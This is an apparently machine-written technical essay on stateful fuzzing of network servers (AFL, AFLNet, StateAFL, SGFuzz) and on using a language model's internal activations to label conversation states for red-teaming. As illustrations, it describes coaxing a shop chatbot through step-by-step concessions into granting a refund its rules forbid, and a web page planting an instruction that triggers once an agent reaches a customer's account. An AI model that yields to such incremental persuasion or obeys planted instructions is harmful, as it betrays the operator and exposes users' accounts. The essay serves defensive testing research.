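# Stateful fuzzing of multi-turn AI systems using states inferred from internal activations

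## How fuzzing works, and how language models carry a conversation

Fuzzing tests software by running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, and recording which ones make it crash. Barton Miller and colleagues built the first such tool in the early 1990s to find out how reliable the standard Unix utilities were. Fuzzers are now routine in security work. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, has helped find over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to *InterceptFuzz* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2026).

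Stateful fuzzing tests software whose response to an input depends on earlier inputs. A file server, for example, treats the same command differently before and after a login. Similarly, a language model may refuse a request in the first message of a conversation but answer it in the tenth. Fuzzers for network servers can infer a server's state, and one of them, StateAFL, does so by hashing part of the server's memory. A hash of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text, might identify the state of a conversation in the same way. Whether it can depends on details of both fuzzers and language models, starting with the loop that most modern fuzzers share.

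### The loop inside a fuzzer

A blackbox fuzzer only runs its target. A whitebox fuzzer analyses the target's code and solves for inputs that will take a given branch, which is thorough and slow. Greybox fuzzing sits in between: the fuzzer mutates inputs more or less blindly, but lightweight instrumentation inside the target shows which mutants did something new. The best-known greybox fuzzer is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski wrote. Zalewski no longer updates it, and a community version, AFL++, has taken its place. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, set out its loop roughly like this:

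1. The tester supplies one or more starting inputs, the seeds, and the fuzzer puts them in a queue.
2. The fuzzer takes a seed from the queue and gives it an *energy*, the number of mutants it will make from that seed before moving on.
3. It makes a mutant by flipping bits, changing numbers, or inserting and deleting blocks of data.
4. It runs the target on the mutant.
5. If the target crashes, the fuzzer saves the mutant as a finding. If the target survives but the run did something new, the mutant joins the queue as a seed. Otherwise the fuzzer throws it away.
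6. Once the energy is spent, the fuzzer goes on to another seed, until time runs out.

Fuzzing depends mostly on two judgements in step 5. The first is whether a run is a failure, and the rule that decides this is called the *oracle*. AFL needs little extra work for its oracle because the operating system reports crashes. The second is whether a run did something new. To judge that, AFL needs a record of which parts of the target the inputs have reached so far, called *coverage*.

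AFL measures coverage by edges, which are jumps from one block of code to the next. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, Zalewski's account of the design, explains how the fuzzer counts them. During compilation, AFL gives each block a random number and inserts a few instructions that run whenever the program moves between blocks. These instructions combine the two blocks' numbers into a position in a 64-kilobyte table and add one to the count there. Counting edges lets AFL distinguish A→B→C→D→E from A→B→D→C→E, which visit the same five blocks in a different order. Because the table is small, two edges sometimes share a position. About 7% of edges collide in a program with 10,000 branches, and about 30% in one with 50,000.

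The fuzzer adds a mutant to the queue only if the mutant reaches a new edge or moves the count for a known edge into a new range (from one pass to two, say, but not from 47 to 48). It discards a mutant that takes a new route through the program if that route adds no new edge or count range. This is deliberate, because there are so many possible routes that keeping a mutant for each would make the queue unmanageable.

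### Why keeping the near misses works

Böhme and colleagues illustrate the effect with a program that crashes on exactly one four-character input, "bad!". Its core is four nested conditions:

```
if s[0] == 'b':
    if s[1] == 'a':
        if s[2] == 'd':
            if s[3] == '!': crash()
```

With 256 possible characters in each position, a tester who generates random strings has one chance in 256⁴, or about one in 4.3 billion, of triggering the crash. The fuzzer instead mutates a stored seed by replacing one randomly chosen character. If the seed is "bill", which passes the first condition, a mutant has a 1/4 chance of changing the right position and a 1/256 chance of getting the right letter, so the chance that it starts with "ba" is 1/1,024. That string reaches a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it in turn. Each of the four steps takes 1,024 mutants on average, so the fuzzer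 needs about 4,000 to reach the crash.

Guided fuzzing needs fewer tries only because it recognises partial success. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook, runs much the same program on 30,000 mutants starting from "good". Blind mutation reached the second condition. The guided version stored "bo", then "baof", then "bad4u", and reached the fourth condition, but it did not trigger the crash.

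Energy explains part of the gap between that result and the ideal 4,000. If the fuzzer makes 65,536 mutants from each seed every time, it makes about 262,000 to reach the same crash, most of them after it has already made the useful discovery. AFLFast, the version of AFL that Böhme and colleagues built, gives each seed little energy at first and raises it exponentially each time it returns to that seed. It also holds back seeds whose path through the program has already received more than its share of inputs. Inputs are spread very unevenly across paths. When the team ran AFL on a small Unix tool for ten minutes, 30% of the paths it found were taken by a single input, while 10% were taken by between 1,000 and 100,000.

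The definition of "new" can greatly affect how much of a program a fuzzer reaches. Zalewski tested several definitions on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to files, starting each time from a dummy text file. Blind fuzzing reached 265 edges over a comparable number of cycles. Keeping inputs that reached new blocks raised that to 1,130, keeping inputs that reached new edges raised it to 2,070, and AFL's full rule, which also uses the counts, reached 2,597. The differences are large, though the test covered only one program and Zalewski wrote the tool being tested. In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski ran AFL on a JPEG decoder, with a text file containing only the word "hello" as its seed. The decoder rejected that file at its first two bytes, but AFL kept each input that got slightly further through the decoder's checks and eventually built valid images.

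### A server that wants a login first

The fuzzing described so far treats each input as a complete test. This doesn't work well for servers, where the response to one message can depend on earlier ones. Meng, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *AFLNet Five Years Later*, give the example of a session with LightFTP, a small file-transfer server. The client must send a user name (USER foo) and then a password (PASS foo) before it can create a directory (MKD demo). Daniele (2024) points out in *Is Stateful Fuzzing Really Challenging?* that AFL and its descendants restart the target after every message. So a fuzzer that mutates the MKD command on its own sends each version to a server where nobody has logged in, and the server rejects them all. The edge map soon stops showing new edges, and the code that creates directories never runs.

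Testers have two workarounds. They can write a wrapper that logs in and then hands over to the fuzzer, but they have to write another by hand for each new state. This approach also misses bugs that depend on a relation between messages, because the fuzzer mutates only the last one. Alternatively, they can join the whole session into a single file with separators between the messages. The fuzzer then mutates the login lines as readily as the command being tested, so the session often fails to reach the intended state.

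Stateful fuzzers take a whole message sequence as the seed and track the server's state as well as its code coverage. AFLNet, the first to combine the two, infers the state from the status codes in the server's replies. Stateful fuzzers don't always beat the joined-up file. Siroš and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated wireless networks, and on two of their three targets the joined-up file covered more branches than an adapted AFLNet in every campaign (one complete fuzzing run). Those protocols, like language models, have no status codes, so the adapted AFLNet used the type of each reply as its state label. The labels may not fully explain the result, because the two fuzzers also used different engines. The team's own tool, which replays a recorded sequence unchanged before it sends the mutated message, did better than both on the same two targets.

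### How a transformer produces a reply

A language model takes a piece of text and computes the probability of every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process each token in stages. A transformer first looks up the token's vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

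Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so a running total passes up through the layers at every token position. Researchers call this total the *residual stream*, and Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, describes the layers as reading from it and writing to it. An *activation* is the vector the model computes at a given layer and position, usually taken from the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine picks one token, usually with some randomness, and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

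Attention links the positions. At each layer, the model computes three more vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and mixes in their values, weighted by how well each key matches. The keys and values of past tokens don't change when new text arrives, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the software stores them in a *KV cache* instead of recomputing them. According to *DropKV* (2026), the model fills the cache in one pass over the prompt, then adds one entry per generated token.

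The cache is large. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) gives its size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head, where a head is one of the parallel units of attention. A modest model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head stores 65,536 numbers for a single token, which is as many as AFL's table has bytes for an entire run.

Chat software builds on this by flattening the whole history into one long prompt, with special tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins, and the model continues it. *Curved Inference* (2025) notes that only the new portion needs computing at each turn, as long as the history fits in the context window, the maximum length of text the model can take in. The model's weights don't change during the conversation. Unlike an FTP server, which records the login in memory the client can't see, a plain chat model keeps no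 such record. The user's first message affects the tenth reply because its text is still in the prompt. If the cached computation is lost, the software can rebuild it from the transcript, which takes some time.

That makes some of a fuzzer's work easier. A tester can return to an earlier point in a conversation by resubmitting the transcript up to that point, and can edit any turn in it, including the model's own. Malformed input is also much less of a problem. In *Enhancing Protocol Fuzzing via LLM-Generated Semantic-Aware Mutators*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran AFLNet for 24 hours against a server for MQTT, a messaging protocol, and the server successfully processed only about 3% of the mutated messages. A language model will accept nearly any string, although it may well refuse the request.

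Randomness makes chat models harder to fuzz. AFL runs each new seed several times to check whether the path changes, and AFLNet assumes that the same messages always produce the same transitions. But when a chat model samples its replies, the same prompt can lead to different conversations.

### Agents, red-teaming and failures that come late

An *agent session* is a conversation with tool calls and an environment. To call a tool, the model writes a request in a set format, for instance to search the web, run a command or send an email. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the transcript, and the model continues from there. The environment is whatever the tools act on, such as files, databases and accounts. The session's state includes the environment as well as the transcript. If the agent deletes a file in its third step, resubmitting the first two steps to the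 model does not bring the file back.

*Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking such a system, by hand or with software, to find harmful behaviour before someone else does. Many attacks need only one message, but others need earlier steps to prepare the way. Suppose a shop's chatbot has instructions to refuse refunds after 30 days, and it does refuse when a customer asks outright. A patient customer might first get it to agree that the parcel came late, then that the 30 days should count from delivery, then that an exception would be fair. Each concession becomes part of the prompt for the next reply, and by the fifth message the chatbot may grant the refund. If the system is an agent, an attacker can also prepare the way through the agent's environment. A web page that the agent opens early on may contain a planted instruction that does nothing until the agent has access to the customer's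 account.

These failures follow the same pattern as the "bad!" program. Suppose one of them requires four particular messages in the right order, and the tester picks each message from a set of 50. Random picking would find the sequence about once in 6.25 million conversations. A fuzzer that could recognise each correct step and save it as a seed would need about 50 tries per step, or 200 in all. Real conversations are less tidy, because many wordings can work and progress is gradual, but the fuzzer's advantage still depends on detecting that the second message got further than the first.

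A fuzzer for conversations needs a signal other than AFL's edge map to detect when a conversation has reached a new state. The code that runs a transformer performs much the same multiplications whether the user wants a recipe or is trying to talk a chatbot out of its refund policy, so a handful of replies would fill the map and nearly every later conversation would add no new edges.

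## How fuzzers for network servers identify the server's state

Fuzzers for network servers have looked for signs of a new state in the server's replies, its memory and named variables in its source code. Each approach has produced a working tool, but in tests of these tools, knowing the state often helped less than one might expect.

### AFLNet: status codes as states

AFLNet starts from recorded traffic between a real client and the server. It cuts each recording into messages and stores the whole sequence as one seed. Then it replays the sequence, waits for the reply to each message and reads its status code. In FTP, for example, 331 means the server requires a password, and 230 means the login succeeded. AFLNet treats each code as a state and records a transition whenever one code follows another. The resulting graph is its *state machine*, which grows during the campaign.

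Meng and colleagues describe a round of fuzzing roughly like this:

1. AFLNet chooses a state. It favours states that few mutants have reached, that it has seldom chosen before, or that led to new coverage when it did choose them.
2. It picks a stored sequence that reaches the chosen state.
3. It splits the sequence into a prefix that brings the server to that state, a middle part to mutate, and a suffix.
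4. It mutates the middle part by replacing, inserting, duplicating or deleting whole messages, or by changing bytes as AFL does.
5. It sends the prefix to a fresh copy of the server, then the mutated part, then the suffix. It includes the suffix because the effect of a mutation may not show until a later reply.
6. It keeps the new sequence as a seed if the server reached a new state, made a new transition or ran a new branch of code.

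Suppose AFLNet has one recorded LightFTP session and chooses state 331. The prefix is USER foo, and the message to mutate is PASS foo. One mutant is PASS bar. The server replies to this message and to the commands in the suffix with 530, "not logged in". AFLNet hasn't seen 530 before, so it saves the sequence. In the streaming server Live555, the same procedure found a transition from the initial state straight to playing, which isn't in the protocol's specification. AFLNet further mutated the sequence that triggered this transition and reached a vulnerability with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

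AFLNet records state transitions in the same table that AFL uses for code edges. Meng and colleagues reserved half the table for transitions and gave each one the position (previous state × 256 + current state), modulo the size of that half. A new transition then has the same effect on the fuzzer as a new edge. Status codes are therefore fairly easy to replace with another state label, because the main loop can stay as it is.

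### How much the status codes help

In 2025 Meng and colleagues published ablations of AFLNet, in which they switched off parts of the fuzzer to find out what each part contributes. They ran each version ten times for 24 hours on 12 servers from ProFuzzBench, a public benchmark.

State labels helped when the fuzzer had no code coverage to guide it. On six of the 12 servers, a version guided only by states covered significantly more code than an unguided version. On two others, it covered only slightly more but matched the unguided version's coverage about four and six times faster, respectively. State guidance made almost no difference on the remaining four, which produced few labels. This test most resembles fuzzing a language model, where code coverage provides almost no information.

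When the fuzzer already had code coverage, adding state labels raised the number of branches covered by an average of 0.01%. Meng and colleagues count a difference as substantial if a random run of one version beats a random run of the other at least 71% of the time. By that standard, state labels raised coverage on one server, Bftpd (by 1.4%), and lowered it on LightFTP (by 2.4%) and OpenSSH (by 1.1%). The fuzzer found many more transitions with state labels; on OpenSSH, the number rose from about 94 to more than 30,000 while code coverage fell.

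The third ablation compared ways of choosing seeds. By default, AFLNet takes seeds in queue order, as AFL does, and switches to choosing by state when it has found nothing new for a while. This mixture covered 1.65% more branches on average than choosing by state alone, but 0.52% fewer than queue order alone. The gap was widest on Pure-FTPd, where queue order reached 1,277 branches, the mixture 1,168 and choosing by state 1,075. Meng and colleagues still recommend the mixture for most purposes because it reaches more states, which is a good reason only if the state labels correspond to real differences in the server.

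### What a status code leaves out

For a fuzzer, a server's state is what one must know about the past to predict its responses to later messages. A status code often doesn't provide this. Natella (2021), in *StateAFL*, points out that the code gives the outcome of the latest request, regardless of what happened earlier in the session. For example, a web server may return 200 both for a request that reads a page and for one that changes an account.

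This leads to two kinds of error. The first, a *false split*, gives one state several identifiers. Natella ran the same two LightFTP sessions through AFLNet and StateAFL and found that the server returned the response codes 230, 215, 257, 200 and 150 while its session data stayed the same. AFLNet counts these codes as five states and may spend time sending the same mutants in each.

A *false merge* gives different states the same identifier. *State Selection Algorithms and Their Impact on The Performance* (Liu, Pham and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using the FTP command NLST, which lists the files that match a pattern. If a client sends NLST * in an empty folder, the pattern matches nothing and most of the matching code never runs. If the client first creates a directory and uploads a file, the same command runs much more of that code. The server returns 250 after both a successful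 listing and a successful upload, so AFLNet puts both situations in one state and averages a promising starting point with a useless one.

The example also casts some doubt on Natella's list of redundant codes, which includes 257, the code a server sends after creating a directory. The server's memory may be the same afterwards, but its disk has changed, so a later NLST may return something different. Even a perfect record of the server's memory would not include that change.

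TLS, which encrypts web traffic, has no status codes. For the related protocol DTLS, AFLNet's developers wrote a parser that builds a substitute code from two fields that give the message's type.

### StateAFL: hashing the server's long-lived memory

StateAFL needs no parser for replies. Natella's starting point is that nearly every server runs some version of this loop:

```
set up the session's data
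repeat:
    set up working memory for one request
    receive the request
    process it
    send the reply
    free the working memory
```

A server must keep whatever it needs from one request to the next in the session's data. This *long-lived data* includes whether the client has logged in and which folder it is in. StateAFL tries to find this data without any knowledge of the protocol, and gives each distinct version of it a number.

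It does this with probes, short function calls that it inserts while the server's source code compiles. It places them wherever the program allocates or frees memory, or sends or receives network data. To save time, StateAFL ignores blocks of up to 64 bytes on the stack (the memory for functions in progress), since these usually hold temporary values. It treats global variables as lasting for the whole run.

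When the server allocates a block of memory, the probe records the block's address, its size and the number of the current exchange (one request and its reply). It also fills the block with zeros. C programs don't normally clear new memory, and any data left over from earlier use would change the hash even though the state was the same.

StateAFL takes a snapshot of the server's memory the first time the server sends data after receiving a request. By then the server has processed the request and updated the session's data. Later sends in the same reply don't trigger another snapshot.

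To separate long-lived from short-lived data, StateAFL waits until the session ends, when it knows how long each block of memory lasted. It then discards every block that the server allocated after the first exchange or freed before the last one. This removes reply buffers and other working memory, but it could also remove real state. For example, if a server creates a user record only after login, in the second or third exchange, StateAFL counts that record as short-lived even if it lasts for the rest of the session.

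StateAFL then hashes the remaining data from each exchange with the *Trend Micro Locality Sensitive Hash* (TLSH), which gives similar digests for similar data. A server's memory contains socket numbers and addresses that the operating system may assign differently on every run. Most hash functions give a completely different result when one bit changes, so with them the same state would rarely get the same hash twice. TLSH, which security researchers use to find similar pieces of malware, computes a short digest from the distribution of bit patterns in the data and includes a formula for the distance between two digests.

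StateAFL turns a digest into a state identifier by finding the nearest digest it has stored. If the distance is within a threshold, the new snapshot gets that digest's identifier. Otherwise, StateAFL stores the new digest with the next unused number. With a threshold of 30, for example, a snapshot at distance 12 from state 2 and 45 from state 5 counts as state 2, while a snapshot whose nearest stored digest is 60 away starts a new state. StateAFL stores only the digest that started each state, so a state can't drift as more snapshots join it.

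The fuzzer receives one identifier per exchange and uses these identifiers the way AFLNet uses status codes. The rest of the method, including how the fuzzer chooses a state and replays the prefix, comes from AFLNet.

Natella also offers a faster mode that hashes memory only for inputs that reach new code. This mode misses inputs that reach a new state through code that earlier inputs already ran, so it wouldn't suit a language model.

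### Setting the threshold

A threshold that is too low causes false splits, and one that is too high causes false merges. The right value depends on how much a server's memory varies from run to run, so StateAFL measures this variation before fuzzing starts. It runs each seed once as a reference and then three more times. After each exchange in the repeat runs, it measures the distance between the digest and the reference digest for the same exchange. Since the messages and the starting state are identical, any distance must come from noise. StateAFL sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of all these distances.

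Natella rejected the maximum because a single odd run could then set the threshold for the whole campaign. With the lower threshold, about a tenth of the repeat snapshots may be too far from their reference to match it, which allows some false splits.

If the seeds are few or short, the calibration may still set the threshold too low. StateAFL therefore raises the threshold by 10, within a range of 5 to 100, whenever five inputs in a row add new states. This would also happen if all five inputs had reached states that really were new, though Natella considers that very unlikely with a well-set threshold.

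A larger problem is that StateAFL's calibration measures how far apart two snapshots of the same state can be, but not how far apart different states are. If logging in changes only a few bytes in a large block of memory, the digests before and after may be closer together than the digests from two runs of the same session. StateAFL would then merge the two states, and the calibration would not reveal the error. This problem also matters for a hash of activations.

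### What the memory states achieved

Natella compared StateAFL with AFLNet and AFLnwe on 13 servers that cover ten protocols. AFLnwe is a version of AFL that sends its inputs over a network but keeps no record of states. Each fuzzer ran four times for 24 hours on each server, for a total of 156 runs. StateAFL worked on 12 of the servers without configuration, and on the other, Forked-daapd, it needed only the names of two library functions.

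On six servers, all three fuzzers covered similar amounts of code. Natella suggests that these servers respond mostly to the current message, so the state makes little difference. On the other seven, both stateful fuzzers covered more code than AFLnwe, with the largest gaps on LightFTP, Exim (a mail server) and TinyDTLS. These results are evidence for handling sessions as sequences of messages with states, but much weaker evidence for using memory hashes over status codes, since AFLNet had most of the same gains.

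All three fuzzers crashed the same four servers, and StateAFL also crashed a fifth, ProFTPD. Natella attributes the extra crash to StateAFL's effect on memory, not to its better knowledge of the state. The bug makes ProFTPD read past the end of a block of memory. ProFTPD allocates memory from its own large pools, so the stray read usually lands on valid memory and doesn't crash the server. StateAFL put more stress on the memory allocator and left the data more fragmented, which made the read more likely to hit an invalid address and cause a crash.

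In *APFuzz*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) later ran StateAFL and AFLNet on the same 13 servers, five times each for 24 hours. StateAFL covered 0.34% fewer branches than AFLNet on average. The table shows their results alongside the number of states each fuzzer inferred in Natella's test.

| Server | States, AFLNet | States, StateAFL | Branch coverage of StateAFL relative to AFLNet (Wang and colleagues) |
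|---|---|---|---|
| Bftpd | 24 | 3 | −5.3% |
| ProFTPD | 26 | 4 | −1.2% |
| Pure-FTPd | 29 | 10 | −8.0% |
| LightFTP | 23 | 11 | −19.6% |
| Dnsmasq | 88 | 52 | +5.3% |
| Forked-daapd | 7 | 4 | −5.6% |
| Kamailio | 13 | 2 | −7.9% |
| OpenSSL | 17 | 2 | −0.4% |
| Dcmtk | 4 | 15 | +0.5% |
| Exim | 12 | 21 | +42.0% |
| Live555 | 10 | 16 | −0.6% |
| OpenSSH | 111 | 153 | −1.3% |
| TinyDTLS | 7 | 9 | −2.4% |

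Natella writes that StateAFL inferred fewer states for almost all the servers, but the count fell on eight and rose on five. A lower count isn't necessarily better. Natella checked LightFTP by hand and found that StateAFL had the login steps right and correctly left the state unchanged for most commands. But some of the 11 states are false splits. StateAFL used seven identifiers for two conditions, a configured data connection and a running file listing, because the session's data also includes port numbers and details of a worker thread.

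On Kamailio and OpenSSL, StateAFL found only two states, one of which is a dummy for the start of the session. This is correct for Kamailio, an internet telephony server that handles each request independently by default. For OpenSSL, Natella found that the long-lived data didn't change during the session, and says that a fuzzer which mutates bytes rarely produces the valid messages needed to reach new states. But even the unmutated seeds should have produced more than one state besides the dummy, because they were recordings of normal use, and an ordinary TLS connection goes through several stages before it carries application data. StateAFL may have discarded the relevant memory as short-lived, though Natella's results don't show whether it did.

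StateAFL covered less code than AFLNet on seven of the eight servers where it inferred fewer states, so the table doesn't support Natella's argument that fewer redundant states mean less wasted fuzzing. It also doesn't show that inferring fewer states reduces coverage, because the two columns come from separate experiments and 13 servers is a small sample. StateAFL's lower coverage may be partly due to speed, since it ran fewer sequences per second than AFLNet on seven of the eight text-based servers in the later test.

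In Natella's own measurements, the extra code barely slowed some servers, but others took about 1.5 times as long, and Dcmtk, the worst case, took about three times as long. Most of the delay came from hashing the snapshots. The delay was most noticeable on servers that handle a session quickly and keep a lot of long-lived data. OpenSSH also needed extra pauses between messages to make its memory more predictable.

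The results on Exim are the strongest evidence for looking inside the server. Wang and colleagues also tested APFuzz and NSFuzz, which read the server's state from its variables, and two fuzzers that infer it from the messages. StateAFL, APFuzz and NSFuzz covered 42% to 46% more of Exim than AFLNet did, while the two message-based fuzzers gained less than 5%. That gap is large enough to take seriously, although the fuzzers also differ in other ways and Exim is only one of 13 servers.

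### Reading the state from program variables

Many programmers store the server's state in a variable with named values, such as INIT or READY. *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (Ba, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) examined 50 widely used open-source protocol implementations and found such variables in all of them. The paper's fuzzer, SGFuzz, searches the source code for variables of *enumerated type*, whose possible values the programmer has listed by name, and inserts a call that reports each new value.

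The main example for SGFuzz is the web server H2O. An HTTP/2 request arrives as frames, and the header frame has to come before the data frames. If a fuzzer sends a data frame and then a header frame, the code for handling each type of frame runs, and a coverage-guided fuzzer counts both handlers as covered. When it later tries the correct order, it finds no new edges and discards the input, even though only the correct order leads to the function that processes the request body. SGFuzz keeps the input because the variable stream->state has taken a new value.

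SGFuzz stores these values in a tree. Each node is a value together with all the values that came before it, so the same value reached through a different sequence counts as a new node. On average, only 68% of the variables SGFuzz picked were state variables. The rest were mostly settings and error codes, which rarely change during a session, so 99.5% of the nodes in the tree still came from state variables.

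Ba and colleagues compared SGFuzz with LibFuzzer, the stateless fuzzer it extends, on eight programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours each. SGFuzz went through about 34 times as many different state sequences but covered only 2.2% more branches. It was about twice as fast at reaching LibFuzzer's final coverage, on average, and at exposing known stateful bugs. It also found 12 new bugs, ten of which depended on the state. These results are more encouraging than StateAFL's and suggest that branch coverage alone can understate the value of tracking states.

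SGFuzz covered less code than LibFuzzer on only one program, the media library Gstreamer. One of Gstreamer's variables holds a confidence score from 1 to 100 for the type of a media stream. SGFuzz treated every score as a state and spent much of its time on changes that led to no new behaviour. When Ba and colleagues removed that variable, SGFuzz reached LibFuzzer's final coverage in about half the time. The same problem could easily occur with a language model's activations, where many numbers may change without any effect a tester cares about.

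APFuzz tries to remove such variables automatically. It first collects every candidate it can find in the source code, which can be far too many. One of the search rules it builds on returned 2,723 variables for Kamailio, where a manual search had found five. APFuzz then runs the server for 30 minutes and keeps variables that take between three and nine different values, preferring those with "state" in their names.

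Across the 13 servers, APFuzz covered 10% more branches than AFLNet on average. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the state variables, because APFuzz also uses a language model to work out the format of binary messages and often runs several times faster than AFLNet. On three servers, including Dnsmasq, its filter left no state variables, yet APFuzz still covered 36% more branches than AFLNet on Dnsmasq. HNPFuzzer, whose main change to AFLNet is speed, gained 34% on the same server.

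*When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ASA-Fuzz, which uses language models to find state variables. One agent reads the source code, another decides which values define the state, and a third adds the code to record them. Other agents write the starting inputs and the mutation functions. ASA-Fuzz keeps an input only if it produces a new combination of recorded values, and does not use code coverage.

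Yin and colleagues tested ASA-Fuzz for two hours on a small program that plays a variant of chess. It reached more than 100,000 different board positions, 929 times as many as AFL++, and typically got about 25 effective moves into a game, compared with at most three for AFL++. AFL++ had slightly higher edge coverage, mostly from code that rejects illegal moves, so code coverage can be a poor guide when the interesting behaviour is in the data. But chess has practically unlimited positions, so any fuzzer that plays legal moves will score well on the number of positions reached. ASA-Fuzz is also supposed to handle false merges, which Yin and colleagues call *state aliasing*, by having an agent refine the definition of the state when progress stalls, but they haven't tested that part.

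None of these methods applies directly to a language model, because no variable in its code records that the user has persuaded it to make an exception. StateAFL's approach is closer to what a conversation fuzzer needs because it works on memory without labels for what it means.

### Choosing which state to fuzz

Once a fuzzer has identified some states, it has to choose which ones to test. Liu and colleagues compared six ways of choosing, all built on AFLNet's code. They first tested AFLNet's three built-in options, which are choosing at random, taking states in turn, and the default, which favours rarely tested and productive states. They ran each option five times for 24 hours on six servers. On every server, the average coverage of the three options differed by no more than 1.2%, so the default did no better than random choice.

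They suspected that the status codes were too coarse, as in the NLST example, and built a new version called AFLNetLegion. It identifies a state by the full sequence of codes since the start of the session, which separates a listing in an empty folder from one that follows an upload. It also replaces AFLNet's rule for choosing states with a formula from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to decide which moves to explore:

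score = D/S + ρ√(2 ln P / S)

Here D is the number of new code sequences found from a state, S is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen it, and P is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen its parent in the tree. The first term favours states that have led to new code sequences, the second favours states that the fuzzer has rarely chosen, and the constant ρ sets the balance between them. AFLNetLegion's other three options apply the formula to both states and seeds, to states only, or to neither.

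AFLNetLegion worked well on the problem that inspired it. Liu and colleagues picked ten hard-to-reach pieces of ProFTPD's pattern-matching code and ran 50 trials of 12 hours each. AFLNetLegion was at least twice as likely as AFLNet to reach each piece, and it sent about 15 times as many NLST commands. But when tested on six whole servers, its coverage was about the same as that of the best built-in option on five and 22% lower on the sixth, OpenSSH.

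The paper gives two main reasons. First, AFLNet and AFLNetLegion ran only about 20 sequences per second, hundreds of times fewer than a fuzzer for ordinary programs, so even a well-chosen state got few tests. Second, random changes to a message usually make it invalid, so the server rejects it in any state. On OpenSSH, less than 1.2% of AFLNetLegion's attempts produced a new sequence of codes, so the formula also had almost no data to use. AFLNet's default option found 89% of its new sequences on that server by starting from the first state, so carefully replaying a longer prefix was of little use.

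A conversation fuzzer should waste few tests on invalid messages, but speed is likely to be a bigger problem. A conversation of several turns with a large model usually takes seconds, so the fuzzer can make far fewer attempts from each state it chooses.

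## What the state of a conversation is, and whether activations record it

A fuzzer that saves conversations by state has to decide when two conversations are in the same state. The definition used for servers, based on predicting later responses, also works for a language model. But for a model it needs a tolerance, because the replies are random, and a limit on which later messages count.

### When two conversations are in the same state

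Two histories are *behaviourally equivalent* if every possible continuation gets the same responses after both. The idea comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about simple machines that read strings of symbols. In the theorem, two strings belong to the same group if exactly the same continuations are valid after each, and these groups are the states of the smallest machine that can tell valid strings from invalid ones.

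For a chat model, the comparison has to be between probabilities. Let h and h′ be two conversation histories, u a series of later user messages, and P(r | h, u) the probability that the model gives the replies r. The histories are in the same state if

distance( P(· | h, u), P(· | h′, u) ) ≤ ε for every u

where ε is the tester's tolerance. One suitable distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two histories give to any one outcome.

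The shop's chatbot has a 30-day limit on refunds. In one conversation, a customer asks about opening hours, gets an answer and says thanks. The chatbot replies, "You're welcome! Is there anything else I can help with?" In another, the customer gets the chatbot to agree that the 30 days should count from a late delivery, then says thanks and receives the same reply. If both customers then ask about gift cards, they will get much the same answer. But if both ask to return a jacket they ordered 40 days ago, the first might succeed 2% of the time and the second 60%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the difference on that one follow-up is enough to count the conversations as being in different states. A fuzzer that labelled states by the latest reply, as AFLNet does with status codes, would treat them as the same state.

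The message that separates two states may also come much later. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which the players keep dropping disks until the board is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column, so quite different boards can allow the same next moves. For one pair of boards, the shortest series of moves that separates them has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ series of 29 moves fail to separate them. In practice, a tester can show that a particular set of follow-ups failed to separate two conversations, but can never establish that the conversations are equivalent.

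Suppose two customers report the same delivery date. One writes "My parcel arrived on 3 March" and the other "The parcel got here on March 3rd". Later questions about refunds or opening hours should get the same range of answers in both conversations. The states are still different, because either customer could ask the chatbot to repeat their first message word for word. If every follow-up counts, almost any change to a transcript creates a new state, and the labels are useless to a fuzzer. The tester therefore has to choose which follow-ups and outcomes matter, such as whether the chatbot grants a refund. Unless the chatbot is sensitive to date formats, the difference in wording won't affect those outcomes, and the fuzzer should give both conversations the same state identifier.

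A smaller problem is that the tolerance doesn't sort conversations into clean groups. If the chance of a refund is 10% after one conversation, 14% after another and 18% after a third, each neighbouring pair is within 5 points but the outer two are not. A conversation fuzzer could handle this as StateAFL does, by comparing each new case with a fixed stored example.

### What corresponds to a server's memory

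In a plain chat system, the closest equivalents to the long-lived data that StateAFL hashes are the transcript and the KV cache. A server's memory may return to its earlier contents after a user logs in and out, but the transcript and cache only grow, even when a user withdraws a request by writing "never mind". A fuzzer that hashed the whole transcript or the whole cache would therefore count every turn as a new state.

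StateAFL's own filter, which discards any memory allocated after the first exchange, would fail in the opposite way. If the chat software allocates cache space turn by turn, the filter would keep only the keys and values from the first exchange. Those never change, so the entire conversation would count as one state.

The activation at the end of a turn doesn't have this problem, because its size doesn't depend on the length of the conversation. In a typical open model with about eight billion parameters, it has 4,096 numbers. The cache for the modest model described earlier would hold about 131 million numbers for a conversation of 2,000 tokens. But the activation isn't memory in the way a server's stored state is. The model computes a new activation at every token, and on the next turn it reads the cached keys and values from all positions. Only a tiny part of those come from the last position.

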